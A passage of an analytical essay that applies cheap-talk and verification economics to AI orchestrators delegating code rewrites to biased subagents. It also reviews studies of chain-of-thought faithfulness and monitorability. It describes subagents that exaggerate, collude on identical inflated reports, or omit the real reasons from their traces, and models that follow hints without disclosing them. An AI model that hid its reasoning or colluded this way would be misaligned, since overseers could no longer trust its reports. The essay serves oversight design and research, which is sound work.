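Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 that evidence of this kind can lead the sender to reveal everything they know. If sellers can prove the quality of their goods or stay silent, but cannot lie, those with the best goods disclose their quality. Buyers then conclude that the silent sellers have worse goods than average. This gives the best of the silent sellers a reason to disclose too, and the process continues until only the sellers with the worst goods have nothing to gain by disclosing.

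The same thing happens in the billing example. Suppose b is 0.12 and the subagent can either prove ω exactly or send nothing. If it proves ω, the orchestrator rewrites ω, which is 0.12 less than the subagent's ideal amount. If the orchestrator rewrites 0.50 after silence, the subagent does better by staying silent whenever ω is between 0.26 and 0.50. An orchestrator that accounts for this rewrites 0.38 after silence, and the subagent then stays silent only when ω is between 0.14 and 0.38. Repeating this reasoning lowers the amount rewritten after silence to 0.26, 0.14, 0.07 and on towards zero. In the end, the orchestrator treats silence as meaning that nothing needs rewriting, and the subagent proves ω every time.

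The orchestrator's loss is then zero, compared with 0.0144 if the subagent decides and 0.0352 under cheap talk. The subagent also gains, because the orchestrator can believe its reports.

This breaks down when a subagent may be silent because it has no proof. For example, some faults might appear only with customer records that the subagent can't share. Suppose the subagent always knows ω but can prove it for only 80% of modules, and the orchestrator ignores unsupported claims. Silence now often means that the subagent has no proof, so the orchestrator responds to it by rewriting 0.385, and a subagent that does have proof hides it when ω is between 0.145 and 0.385. The orchestrator's loss is 0.023, which is higher than if it let the subagent decide. Asking for advice becomes better only if the subagent can prove ω for at least about 93% of modules.

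A checkable trace also stops helping when the evidence takes up too much context to read. Test output for a few thousand lines of code can fill much of a context window, and an orchestrator that never opens it has only the subagent's unverified claims to rely on, as in cheap talk.

### How reliable a check has to be

Suppose the orchestrator can check a report, and the check reveals ω with probability p, whatever ω is and whatever the subagent reported. When the check fails, the orchestrator knows that it failed and reads the report as cheap talk. The check doesn't change what the subagent reports, because the report matters only when the check fails. The expected loss from advice is therefore (1 − p)L(b), where L(b) is the loss from cheap talk, and advice beats authority if

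- p > 1 − b²/L(b)

If each check also costs c, in the same units as the loss, the condition becomes

- p > 1 − (b² − c)/L(b)

| Bias b | p needed if checks are free | p needed if each check costs 0.001 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | No p is high enough |
| 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

When a subagent is nearly unbiased, letting it decide loses so little that even a very good check doesn't make asking for advice the better choice. If c is greater than b², checking loses more than it saves by removing the bias. Checks improve advice most when the bias is large, which is also when the orchestrator has most reason to distrust the subagent.

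### Checking after the act

In the table, the orchestrator can check only before anyone acts. Often it can instead let the subagent act, run the same check afterwards, and replace the subagent's rewrite with the right one if the check reveals ω. If the orchestrator can undo the act completely, the loss under authority is (1 − p)b². The factor (1 − p) and the term c now apply to both authority and advice, so the comparison is again between b² and L(b), and authority has the smaller loss for any bias below about 0.289.

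If b is 0.12 and p is 0.5, for example, the loss is 0.0176 for advice with a check beforehand, 0.0144 for authority with no check, and 0.0072 for authority with a check afterwards. These figures exclude the resources used for checking.

This is consistent with the earlier result that correcting a subagent's work leads it to inflate its proposals, because in that case the orchestrator worked out ω from the proposal itself. Here the orchestrator checks the module, so a larger rewrite wouldn't change what it finds. But it has to let the rewrite stand when the check fails, because otherwise the subagent has a reason to inflate again.

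Checking therefore favours advice mainly when the orchestrator must check before the subagent acts. For example, restoring the old code doesn't recall invoices already sent to customers. Even a little lasting harm can make advice the better choice. If p is 0.9 and b is 0.12, advice is better once each reversed action leaves harm of more than 0.0023, which is less than a sixth of the loss from the bias itself. Changes to a separate copy of the code probably leave almost no lasting harm, so the subagent might as well go ahead.

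### Paying for checks

An orchestrator doesn't have to check everything. Halac and Yared (2020) studied a principal who can pay to verify what a biased agent knows. They found that if verification is cheap enough, the best rule is a cap with an escape clause. The agent may choose any action up to the cap, or ask for a check and receive the action that the verified facts justify.

A simple version for the billing example lets the subagent ask for a check whenever its preferred rewrite exceeds the cap. If b is 0.12 and a check always works and adds 0.005 to the loss, the best cap is 0.07. The subagent then asks for a check on 93% of modules, and the total loss, including the checks, is 0.0048, compared with 0.0121 for the best cap without checks. Once each check adds more than about 0.013, the orchestrator does better never to check. The switch is abrupt because the subagent's bias is the same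 for every module, so if one rewrite is worth checking, nearly all of them are.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) studied a principal with one item to give to one of several agents, all of whom want it. In their best rule, a favoured agent gets the item without a check unless another agent's claimed value, minus the cost of checking it, exceeds a threshold. In that case, the principal checks the strongest claim and gives that agent the item only if the claim is true. An orchestrator could use the same rule to assign one large block of computing time.

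In these two models the principal can promise to carry out its checks. *Why a Group Needs a Leader* (Dessein, 2007) drops that assumption. Committee members make cheap-talk claims about the quality of their ideas, and the group can then hold a discussion, which takes resources but may reveal the truth. It does so only if the discussion seems worthwhile at the time. An orchestrator would often find it hard to keep a promise to check, because if the threat of a check has made every report honest, it learns nothing from checking and has a reason to skip it. Having a separate program check a fixed share of reports removes that reason.

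The prospect of discussion still makes the first claims more informative if one member is a leader with the final say. The leader's own idea is the default, so a member with a mediocre idea gains little by promoting it, whereas majority voting has no default and members promote their ideas regardless of merit. But the leader can misjudge when to investigate. If conflicts are large and the problem is complex, she holds too little discussion and tends to stick with her own mediocre ideas. Dessein finds that an independent moderator can then do better. An orchestrator that has already formed a plan may have the same weakness, which is a reason to let something else decide when to check.

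### Catching lies

A check can support complete honesty even if it only shows whether a report is false. Balbuzanov (2019) showed that a small chance of catching a lie can be enough, provided the conflict of interest is also small.

In the billing example with b at 0.12, a 7% chance of detection is enough to make honesty the subagent's better choice. Suppose that when the orchestrator catches a false report above 0.5, it assumes the module was fine and rewrites nothing, and when it catches one below 0.5, it assumes the opposite and rewrites everything. If a subagent finds that ω is 0.40, its ideal is 0.52. If it tells the truth, it gets 0.40, for a loss of 0.0144. If it reports 0.52, it usually gets 0.52, but 7% of the time it gets no rewrite, so its average loss is 0.0189.

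This is far below the 59% in the table, because the orchestrator responds to a lie with an outcome much worse for the subagent than it would get by telling the truth. But the conclusions that justify this response are strained. A subagent that likes big rewrites has no obvious reason to file a low report on a module that is faulty throughout. If the orchestrator drew the more natural conclusion that the subagent had overstated slightly, it would impose hardly any penalty. So 7% is better read as the best that detection could achieve than as a target for a real system.

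Dziuda and Salas (2018) studied senders who always want to seem as good as possible. In their model, senders with the worst facts lie and imitate those with the best, while those in the middle tell the truth. If an orchestrator's subagents always want to rewrite as much as they can, a report that the whole module is broken would deserve the most suspicion.

### Readable traces, faithful traces and checkable work

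This theory requires something that the subagent can't fake, and a reasoning trace may or may not qualify. A trace is readable if the orchestrator can follow it, and faithful if it states the considerations that produced the answer. Work is checkable if the orchestrator can confirm it by other means, such as running a test, verifying a proof or opening a cited source.

Suppose the subagent lists seven functions in its trace that assume the old tax rule and concludes that the system should rewrite 42% of the module. The trace is easy to read, but it is unfaithful if the subagent chose a large rewrite out of habit and found the seven functions afterwards. The orchestrator can still test the functions, and if they fail, they need rewriting regardless of why the subagent proposed the rewrite.

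Checkable work is evidence about ω, and a faithful trace is also evidence about b. If a trace shows the subagent finding that 0.30 of the code needs rewriting and then adding some more for neatness, the orchestrator can remove exactly the excess. Tests can't always reveal that excess, because code rewritten unnecessarily may still pass them. But when the trace and the tests conflict, the tests deserve more weight. Experiments on teams of language models suggest that a manager's power to demand revisions may help only where the manager can verify the work.

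A trace can look like a proof even when one of its steps is invalid. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, gave models hard mathematical problems and found traces that reach a correct answer through a plainly illogical step, with no sign of the gap. When the researchers showed the same model that step in a separate session, it classified the step as illogical. An orchestrator can therefore ask a fresh model to check individual steps without knowing whether the trace is faithful.

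### How often traces disclose what drove an answer

Researchers usually test whether a reasoning trace is faithful by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, so a faithful trace should mention it. In a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

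Those models are now old. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the experiment on 12 newer or comparable open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Based on a judge model's classifications, they acknowledged relying on the hint in their traces in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not acknowledge the hints noticeably more often than smaller ones.

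The kind of hint mattered a great deal.

| Hint | Traces that acknowledged it |
| :- | :- |
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The answer the automated grader expects | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

The low figures at the top are a problem for orchestrators because a briefing that calls the invoicing module "probably a small job" puts similar social pressure on a subagent, which may then agree without disclosing why. An orchestrator that wants an independent opinion should leave its own guess out of the briefing.

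Young also compared the traces with the final answers, using a rougher keyword search. The hint appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of the traces and none of the answers. By default, a Claude Code orchestrator gets only a subagent's final message, so it would see the text that is less likely to mention the hint.

These percentages depend heavily on how the traces are judged. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 traces. Keyword matching alone classed 74.4% as faithful, keyword matching backed by a panel of models 82.6%, and the single judge model 69.7%. For the professor hint, the panel method gave 97.3% and the single judge 53.9%. Nearly all the traces mentioned the professor, but the judge model often classed them as not presenting the professor's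 view as a reason for the answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by another. The apparent improvement on the 2025 figures may therefore come partly or wholly from a change of method. Young also worded the hints more explicitly, which may have made models more likely to mention them.

A trace that doesn't mention the hint isn't necessarily unfaithful either. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) reports that many traces that fail the hint test pass other measures of faithfulness, more than half of them for some models. Models given more room to reason mentioned the hint much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Some traces may therefore just be incomplete, which is somewhat reassuring about the subagent's honesty, but an orchestrator that needs the missing consideration still doesn't have it.

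Planted hints are also artificial. Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models without them, using 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a river lies south of a certain place and whether that place lies south of the river. A model that consistently gives the same answer to both must be wrong about one of them, yet its traces usually contain a plausible argument for each answer. By a fairly strict criterion, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Some of this may happen because different wording leads a model to recall different facts, though the researchers found signs of the bias inside the models before the reasoning began. An orchestrator can use the same method by asking one fresh subagent whether most of the module needs rewriting and another whether most of it can stay.

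### Simple influences and complicated ones

The most reassuring results come from clues that are hard to use. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports experiments by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, on three models and 131 clues of varying difficulty. The models had failed the math problems in the experiments ten times out of ten, so a right answer meant that the model had used the clue. Some clues were so complicated that the models had to reason in writing to use them. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

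Models often failed to mention very simple clues. Even so, another model that read only the question, the trace and the answer could tell when something other than ordinary problem-solving was going on, detecting 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagging 3.8% of those that didn't. At those rates, if only one subagent in a hundred relied on something improper, about four in five alarms would be false. METR also used prompts that made models follow the clues reliably, which might have made them more open about using them.

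Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found the same pattern in 11 models, most of them newer. With simple hints, the rate at which models followed the hint without disclosing it exceeded the no-hint baseline by 3 to 38 percentage points, and the excess was highest for GPT-5.5. With hints that needed computation, the excess was at most 5 points. It isn't clear whether the models were unable to follow the harder hints silently or just less inclined to. In another experiment, models rarely hid their use of a hint even when they could have worked it out without writing anything, so their disclosure seems to be partly a habit, which training could change.

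In the billing example, a trace is more likely to reveal an elaborate plan to mislead the orchestrator than a habit of rewriting an extra 12%. The subagent would probably have to work out the plan in writing, but the habit requires no reasoning, so it's the kind of influence a trace is most likely to omit.

The 70% from Young's experiment can't be used as p, because p is the chance that a check succeeds when the orchestrator can see whether it has succeeded. A trace that omits the real reason looks just like one that includes it, so the orchestrator can't see this. We therefore can't conclude that an orchestrator should ask a subagent with a bias of 0.12 for advice just because 70% exceeds 0.59.

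Reading the trace can still be worthwhile if the subagent's bias is unintentional. Suppose the trace shows the true ω in 70% of cases and ω + 0.12 in the rest, and the orchestrator always believes it. The orchestrator then makes the error it would get by delegating in only 30% of cases, so its average loss is 0.0043 instead of 0.0144. Apart from the effort of reading, it can't do worse than delegating. This is no longer guaranteed if the subagent adjusts its trace to what the orchestrator will believe.

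### Whether traces will stay informative

A trace is good evidence only if the model can't easily shape it for the reader. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what their traces contained. OpenAI's less encouraging November paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), reported that models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase their control over what they write. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that models are becoming harder to oversee.

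A model's internal states may offer another source of evidence. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which simple classifiers read those states before the model had written anything and predicted whether it would use a hint. Their predictions were as accurate as those of a language model that read the whole trace. An orchestrator could use such classifiers only with access to the subagent's internals, which it normally lacks when the subagent comes from an outside vendor.

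Developers can also add a training stage that rewards a model when its trace is informative about its output, as *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes. This stage improved monitoring in three models whose traces had become less informative, and in others whose traces had not been degraded. However, the reward depends on how informative the trace is about the output, not on whether the trace is accurate. A subagent that wrote "this module needs 0.42 rewritten" and then rewrote 0.42 of it would score well even if only 0.30 needed rewriting.

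## What changes when several subagents advise or act at once?

An orchestrator that can't check a subagent's report can ask a second subagent the same question and compare the answers. Whether this helps depends mostly on which way each subagent is biased.

### Two advisers on one question

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) extends Crawford and Sobel's model by giving the receiver two senders who both know the state. The senders speak in turn, and the second hears the first.

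In the billing example, suppose a cautious subagent wants to rewrite 0.12 less than the orchestrator does, and an eager one wants to rewrite 0.12 more. The cautious subagent reports first. The orchestrator follows that report unless the eager subagent names a figure at least 0.24 higher, and then it follows the eager one's figure. If ω is 0.30, the cautious subagent's best report is 0.30. The eager subagent wants 0.42, but the lowest figure it can object with is 0.54. Since 0.30 and 0.54 are equally far from 0.42, it doesn't object. If the cautious subagent reported 0.25, the eager one would object with 0.49, and the orchestrator would rewrite 0.49 instead of the 0.30 it would have rewritten if the cautious subagent had told the truth.

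This works until ω reaches 0.76. Beyond that, an objection would have to exceed the whole module, so the orchestrator learns only that ω is between 0.76 and 1, and it rewrites 0.88 of the module. The orchestrator's expected loss is (2/3)b³, or 0.0012, where b is the eager subagent's bias. The loss is 0.0352 with the eager subagent's advice alone and 0.0121 with the best cap.

Two subagents with opposed biases can help the orchestrator even when each would be useless alone. With biases of 0.30 in opposite directions, for example, they together reveal ω exactly whenever it is below 0.40, for a loss of 0.018. The benefit disappears if the subagent that speaks last has a bias of 0.50 or more. The 2001 version of *A Model of Expertise* adds that a longer debate, with a chance of rebuttal, can fully reveal the state.

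The scheme is fragile, though, because the eager subagent is indifferent between objecting and not objecting. If it misreads ω as 0.32, it wants 0.44, which is closer to 0.54 than to 0.30, so it objects and the orchestrator rewrites far too much. Requiring a gap of 0.34 would allow for misreadings of up to 0.05, but the cautious subagent could use up that allowance by understating ω.

A second adviser with a bias in the same direction adds nothing. In an example from Krishna and Morgan, two advisers have biases of 0.025 and 0.111. Consulting only the less biased adviser leaves a loss of 0.0083. In the best equilibrium where both reports affect the decision, the loss is 0.0247, because the top interval runs from 0.34 to 1 instead of from 0.60 to 1. The orchestrator should therefore consult only the less biased adviser.

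### When the advisers are copies

Copies of one model with the same instructions probably have the same biases, so the orchestrator gains little from asking several of them. It could try to give one copy the opposite bias by telling it to argue for leaving the code alone. But an instruction may only weaken a bias, as the request to preserve the original code did in Zhu and colleagues' tests. In that case, the orchestrator should consult only the copy with the instruction.

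Asking the copies separately can make honesty an equilibrium, but a fragile one. Suppose each has a bias of 0.12, neither sees the other's report, and the orchestrator believes the lower of the two. If one copy reports the true 0.30, the other gains nothing by reporting 0.42. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 1999) identifies two weaknesses in equilibria of this kind. They fail if there is even a small chance that an adviser has misread the true value, because the orchestrator then has to treat a disagreement as a possible mistake, and each adviser can gain by shading its report. The equilibria are also open to collusion. If both copies report 0.42, neither has any reason to go lower, and both get exactly what they want. Copies may not need to communicate to do this, since the same reasoning could lead each to add 0.12.

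Copies may also share their mistakes. Suppose each subagent's typical error is 0.10. If the errors are independent, the average of four reports has a typical error of 0.05. If 60% of the error variance is common to all four, the average has a typical error of 0.084, and adding more copies cannot bring it below 0.077. Averaging also does not reduce the shared bias of 0.12.

### Decisions with more than one part

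Battaglini's main result is that two advisers can reveal everything when a decision has two parts. Suppose the orchestrator must choose what fraction of the invoicing module and what fraction of the tax module to rewrite, and two subagents have read both. If one is biased only about invoicing and the other only about tax, the orchestrator can ask each about the module it isn't biased about.

The method also works when both subagents are biased about both modules. Suppose subagent A wants to rewrite 0.12 too much of the invoicing module and 0.06 too much of the tax module, while subagent B wants to rewrite 0.06 and 0.12 too much. To find x and y, the right amounts of invoicing and tax to rewrite, the orchestrator asks A for x + 2y and B for 2x + y, then solves the two equations. If x is 0.30 and y is 0.20, the honest answers are 0.70 and 0.80. If A answers 0.73 instead, the orchestrator calculates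 that x is 0.29 and y is 0.22, and A's loss rises from 0.0180 to 0.0185. Its loss rises by the same amount if it answers 0.67. Because B's answer fixes 2x + y, A can get more of one module rewritten only by accepting less of the other, and any such trade increases its loss.

Battaglini (2002), the published version, states that full revelation is generally possible however large the conflict of interest. With squared losses, the advisers can't profit from agreeing on their answers beforehand, because at least one would do better by breaking the agreement.

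The orchestrator must know the direction of each bias, and the directions must differ. If A and B were copies with the same two biases, the orchestrator would have to ask both for the same combination of x and y, which isn't enough to find x or y. In theory any difference is enough, but a small one makes the calculated values very sensitive to errors in the subagents' answers. If B's biases were 0.12 and 0.07, an error of 0.01 in one answer would shift the calculated y by 0.12.

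A limited range of possible states can also prevent full revelation. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) gives the example of a fixed budget for education, the military and healthcare, where one adviser favours education and another the military. Their reports may together call for more than the whole budget. The policymaker then knows that somebody has lied but not who, and needs a response that rewards neither. Ambrus and Takahashi show that no such response exists when the biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions. Full revelation remains possible if the two biases' sizes add up to at most half the greatest distance between two possible states. For the two modules that limit is 0.71, and the biases of A and B add up to 0.27.

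### Subagents whose actions have to fit together

Subagents often work on different parts of a system at the same time. Suppose the invoicing subagent and the tax subagent each decide how far to move their own module from an old data format to a new one. Each module has its own ideal extent of migration, which only its subagent knows, and any mismatch between the modules requires conversion code.

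*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) shows that an orchestrator does not always need to make the decisions itself, even when it matters a great deal that they fit together. In the paper's model, each of two divisions loses the squared distance between its decision and its own best amount, plus w times the squared distance between the two decisions. Each division's manager puts weight λ on that division's result and 1 − λ on the other's, with λ between 1/2 and 1. Either the managers exchange one message each and then decide at the same time, or both report to a headquarters that values the two divisions equally and makes both decisions.

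The table applies their formulas to the two subagents. The talk columns show how much of the variance in a module's best amount remains unknown to the listener. The losses are multiples of the two modules' combined variance.

| Own weight λ | Need for fit w | Unknown after talk between subagents | Unknown after talk to orchestrator | Loss if subagents decide | Loss if orchestrator decides |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
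| 0.6 | 0.1 | 8.9% | 0.9% | 0.146 | 0.151 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 6.4% | 3.6% | 0.420 | 0.421 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 5.6% | 4.7% | 0.495 | 0.496 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 23.4% | 2.7% | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| 1 | 1 | 18.2% | 10.0% | 0.500 | 0.460 |
| 1 | 4 | 15.6% | 12.9% | 0.567 | 0.539 |

Each subagent always tells the orchestrator more than it tells the other subagent, because the orchestrator's goals are closer to its own. But as w rises, reports to the orchestrator become less informative and communication between the subagents becomes more informative. An orchestrator that cares more about fit pays less attention to what each module needs, so each subagent exaggerates more to compensate. Subagents that care more about fit adjust more readily to what they tell each other, so they have less need to exaggerate.

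Alonso and colleagues prove that local authority is better for any w if λ is below 17/28, or about 0.61, and for any λ if w is small enough. When each subagent's objective covers only its own module, the orchestrator should make the decisions once w exceeds about 0.19.

The gaps in the table are mostly small, and with λ at 0.6 and w at 1 or more, it hardly matters who decides. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.6 matters more. At w = 1, it lowers the loss from 0.500 to 0.420 if the subagents decide, and from 0.460 to 0.421 if the orchestrator does. General Motors did something similar in the 1920s. It left authority with its divisions but set up committees where their engineers could exchange information, and it tied managers' bonuses to the profits of the whole company as well as their own division's. An orchestrator could tell each subagent that its work counts as finished only when the other module's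 tests pass too.

The result for local authority also depends on whether the subagents can talk to each other. If they can't, the loss at λ = 0.6 and w = 1 rises from 0.420 to 0.672, far above the orchestrator's 0.421. Subagents that can message only the orchestrator should therefore not make such decisions separately, unless fit matters very little.

Having subagents act in turn also favours letting the orchestrator decide. A manager who decides first can choose what suits its own division, knowing that the second manager will have to adjust. The second manager therefore has more reason to mislead the first beforehand. Headquarters does better for any λ above 1/2 once w is large enough, although local authority still does better if λ is close enough to 1/2. Two subagents that each merge their work when they finish are in this position, because the first to merge in effect sets the data format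 for both.

### Splitting authority over linked decisions

An orchestrator can also keep one decision and hand over a related one. *Shared Control and Strategic Communication* (Alonso, 2009) studies a principal and an informed agent who must jointly set the levels of two activities. Giving the agent control of one activity improves its reports about the other if the two are complements, meaning that more of one makes more of the other worthwhile. It makes those reports worse if the activities are substitutes.

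Rewriting code and writing new tests for it are probably complements. Suppose each extra unit of one raises the best level of the other by half a unit, and the subagent acts as if the need for both were 20% greater than it is. If the orchestrator controls both activities, the subagent wants the orchestrator to overestimate the need by 20%. If the subagent controls the tests, it wants an overestimate of only 12.5%. This is because the orchestrator expects more tests than it would have chosen, which makes a larger rewrite worthwhile, so the subagent gets some of what it wants without exaggerating.

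Patching old functions and writing replacements for them are more like substitutes. If each extra unit of one lowered the best level of the other by 0.3, splitting control would raise the amount the subagent wants to exaggerate from 20% to 31%. Alonso finds that one party should control both activities when they are substitutes. When they are complements, the principal gains from splitting control only if the conflict is mild and the agent tends to overstate, as a subagent that edits slightly too much would.

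### An experiment with managers and agents

*Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination* (Brandts and Cooper, 2025) tested a related problem on 567 people in 189 groups, each made up of a manager and two agents. In each of 18 rounds, the two agents needed to end up with the same option out of five. One agent always preferred option 5 and the other always preferred option 1. The best option for the group changed at random from round to round, and the agents knew which it was but the manager didn't. Always choosing option 3 was safe and treated both agents equally, but it was best for the group in only one of the five possible situations.

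The groups played under seven arrangements. In some, participants could send only fixed messages, such as the number of the current situation, and in others they had two minutes of free chat. The table covers the last nine rounds. A gain of 0% matches the result of always choosing option 3, and 100% is the best possible result.

| Who chose | Communication | Choices matched | Share of possible gain |
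| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Agents | None | 69.5% | −108.3% |
| Agents | Fixed messages between agents | 77.8% | −57.5% |
| Agents | Fixed advice from manager | 69.5% | −77.4% |
| Manager | Fixed reports from agents | 99.6% | 6.5% |
| Agents | Chat between agents | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| Agents | Chat including manager | 90.9% | 2.8% |
| Manager | Chat including manager | 100.0% | 44.3% |

Only the last arrangement did significantly better than the safe option. Agents who chatted with each other usually matched, but they often settled for option 3. Of the groups in which the manager could only give advice in the chat, four reached the maximum, but five were among the nine worst groups with chat.

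In theory, a manager who decides should learn nothing from two agents with opposite interests. But with fixed reports, 58% of the agents' messages were true. Managers wasted much of this information. When both agents reported the same situation, they were right 98% of the time, yet managers failed to act on the shared report in 18% of those cases. Over the whole experiment, managers would have captured 24% of the possible gain if they had followed the reports when they agreed and chosen option 3 otherwise. They actually did slightly worse than the safe option.

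With free chat, at least one agent told the manager the true situation in 68% of rounds, and an agent lied in only 3%. When an agent lied, the other corrected it 40% of the time. Brandts and Cooper then added many features of chat to the fixed messages, including corrections and the option of staying silent. Performance didn't improve, and lying fell by less than half as much as it had with chat. It's still unclear why free chat makes people so much more honest, so it's hard to say whether language models would respond the same way.

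The experiment doesn't directly test Alonso and colleagues' model, in which each manager knows something the other doesn't. Brandts and Cooper cite a separate experiment by Evdokimov and Garfagnini that tested that model and supported its predictions.

### Two subagents in one codebase

The simplest way to prevent mismatches is to have several subagents advise and only one model write. A similar arrangement worked best in Brandts and Cooper's study, and it would let subagents read and correct each other's reports. But the managers in that study could trust matching reports because the agents had opposite interests. Two copies of a model that like large rewrites could easily agree on the same exaggeration.

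A single writer also depends more on summaries. If the orchestrator writes both modules, it knows each one only through a report, whereas a subagent that writes its own module needs a report only on the other module. When λ and w are both 1 in the table, the orchestrator has an advantage of 0.04, which disappears if messages lose a further 14% of the variance because they are short.

Some parts of a codebase also need to fit together more than others. Both modules have to store a tax rate in the same way, as 0.2 or as 20, but neither depends on how the other names its internal variables. The orchestrator can ask both subagents about the shared format and settle it before either starts to write, then leave the internal code to them. It should also run tests that use both modules together, because each module can pass its own tests even if they store the rate differently. It can't count on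 the subagents to notice this kind of mismatch, given how readily the models in Shen and colleagues' teams approved one another's code.

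## Do human and model advisers hide as much as the theory predicts?

The case for handing over the decision depends on how little a biased adviser can credibly say. If real advisers reveal more than the theory predicts, an orchestrator that only asks for advice loses less than it would in equilibrium. Economists have tested this on people since the 1990s, and there are now results for language models too.

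### People say more than equilibrium allows

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003), students played a game close to the billing example. A sender saw a number, equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the number, while the sender earned most if the action exceeded the number by a fixed gap d, which both players knew. No two students played each other more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

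The table gives the link between number and message as a correlation, where 0 means the messages were uninformative. The last column shows what the receiver would have earned if the sender had taken its own favourite action.

| Gap d | Link in equilibrium | Link observed | Receiver's payoff in equilibrium | Payoff observed | Payoff if the sender decides |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 110.0 | 101.8 | 102 to 110 |
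| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 95.4 | 93.5 | 102.0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 87.4 | 83.7 | 88.9 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 71.6 | 65.8 | 62.9 |

With a gap of 4, half the distance between the lowest and highest numbers, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information. The students' messages were still informative. The number averaged 2.9 when the sender said "1" and 6.0 when the sender said "9", which happened in 332 of 580 rounds.

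The receivers didn't benefit from this. They averaged 65.8 points because they trusted the messages too much, and would have averaged 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. When the message was "5", for example, the true number averaged 3.3, but the receivers' choices averaged 4.3. A receiver who knew what each message usually meant could have averaged about 77. A group that played 31 rounds at the same gap showed no clear improvement.

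Extra honesty also didn't make advice better than delegation at moderate gaps. In these sessions, receivers would have earned more by letting the sender decide when the gap was 1.2 or 2, and by keeping the decision when it was 4, as Dessein's result suggests. The ranking at 2 is close, however, and it reversed in another session that penalised large errors less. There, advice gave receivers 94.9 points, while the sender's favourite action would have given them 91.6.

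Cai and Wang could sort about three quarters of the students into types by how many steps ahead they seemed to reason. Some senders told the truth, and some receivers believed what they were told. Senders who reasoned one step further named the action they wanted, which was the number plus d, and receivers who anticipated this subtracted d from what they heard.

### Does a dislike of lying explain it?

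If advisers find lying unpleasant or are penalized for it, they will exaggerate less than their other interests suggest. Suppose we apply the model in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* to the billing example, with b at 0.12 and a subagent that minds overstating ω as much as it minds an error of the same size in the rewrite. The subagent's overstatement then starts at zero for the smallest jobs and levels off at about 0.12. An orchestrator that knows this can work out ω exactly up to about 0.83, above which all reports are the same. Its expected loss is about 0.0004, compared with 0.0144 if the subagent decides. A strong enough dislike of lying can therefore reverse the usual ranking and make asking for advice better than letting the subagent decide.

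It is less clear whether people dislike lying that much. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof measured this in a separate game, in which workers saw a number from 1 to 6 and earned more by claiming a higher one. They found that 34% of workers always told the truth and 39% always claimed 6. But this behavior hardly predicted who lied in the main experiment (correlation 0.10), where interests usually agreed and a lie paid off only occasionally. People who refuse to lie when lying would earn them more in every round apparently have less trouble with an occasional lie.

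### Managers who could choose

Lai and Lim (2012), as summarized by Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, let managers choose between asking workers for advice and delegating the decision to them. In theory, managers should do much better by asking for advice in one game and by delegating in the other. Behaviour largely fitted the theory, but many managers kept the decision in the game where they should have delegated. Lai and Lim suggest that these managers expected workers to reveal something useful because they wouldn't be fully strategic. That expectation isn't foolish, given how Cai and Wang's senders behaved.

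Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's own experiment used the game described earlier in terms of a patch, a partial rewrite and a replacement. The two sides agree in three situations, and in the fourth the manager wants a patch and the worker a replacement. Here the manager can delegate and also choose which actions to permit. If c is the chance of conflict and the other three situations are equally likely, her expected payoff is

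- 93.3 − 83.3c if she permits all three actions
- 63.3 + 16.7c if she permits only a patch or a partial rewrite
- 26.7 + 93.3c if she permits only a patch

She should therefore permit everything when c is below 30%, exclude replacement when c is between 30% and 48%, and insist on a patch when c is above 48%. Advice does no better than the best of these permitted sets if neither side randomizes, but it does better than any of them if both sides do, which is an equilibrium when c is between about 23% and 53%.

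The 466 participants at the University of Amsterdam faced a 25%, 40% or 60% chance of conflict. They played 20 rounds with advice only and 20 with delegation only, then 20 in which the manager chose between the two. They changed partners every round. In the table, gains are relative to always choosing a patch.

| | 25% conflict | 40% conflict | 60% conflict |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
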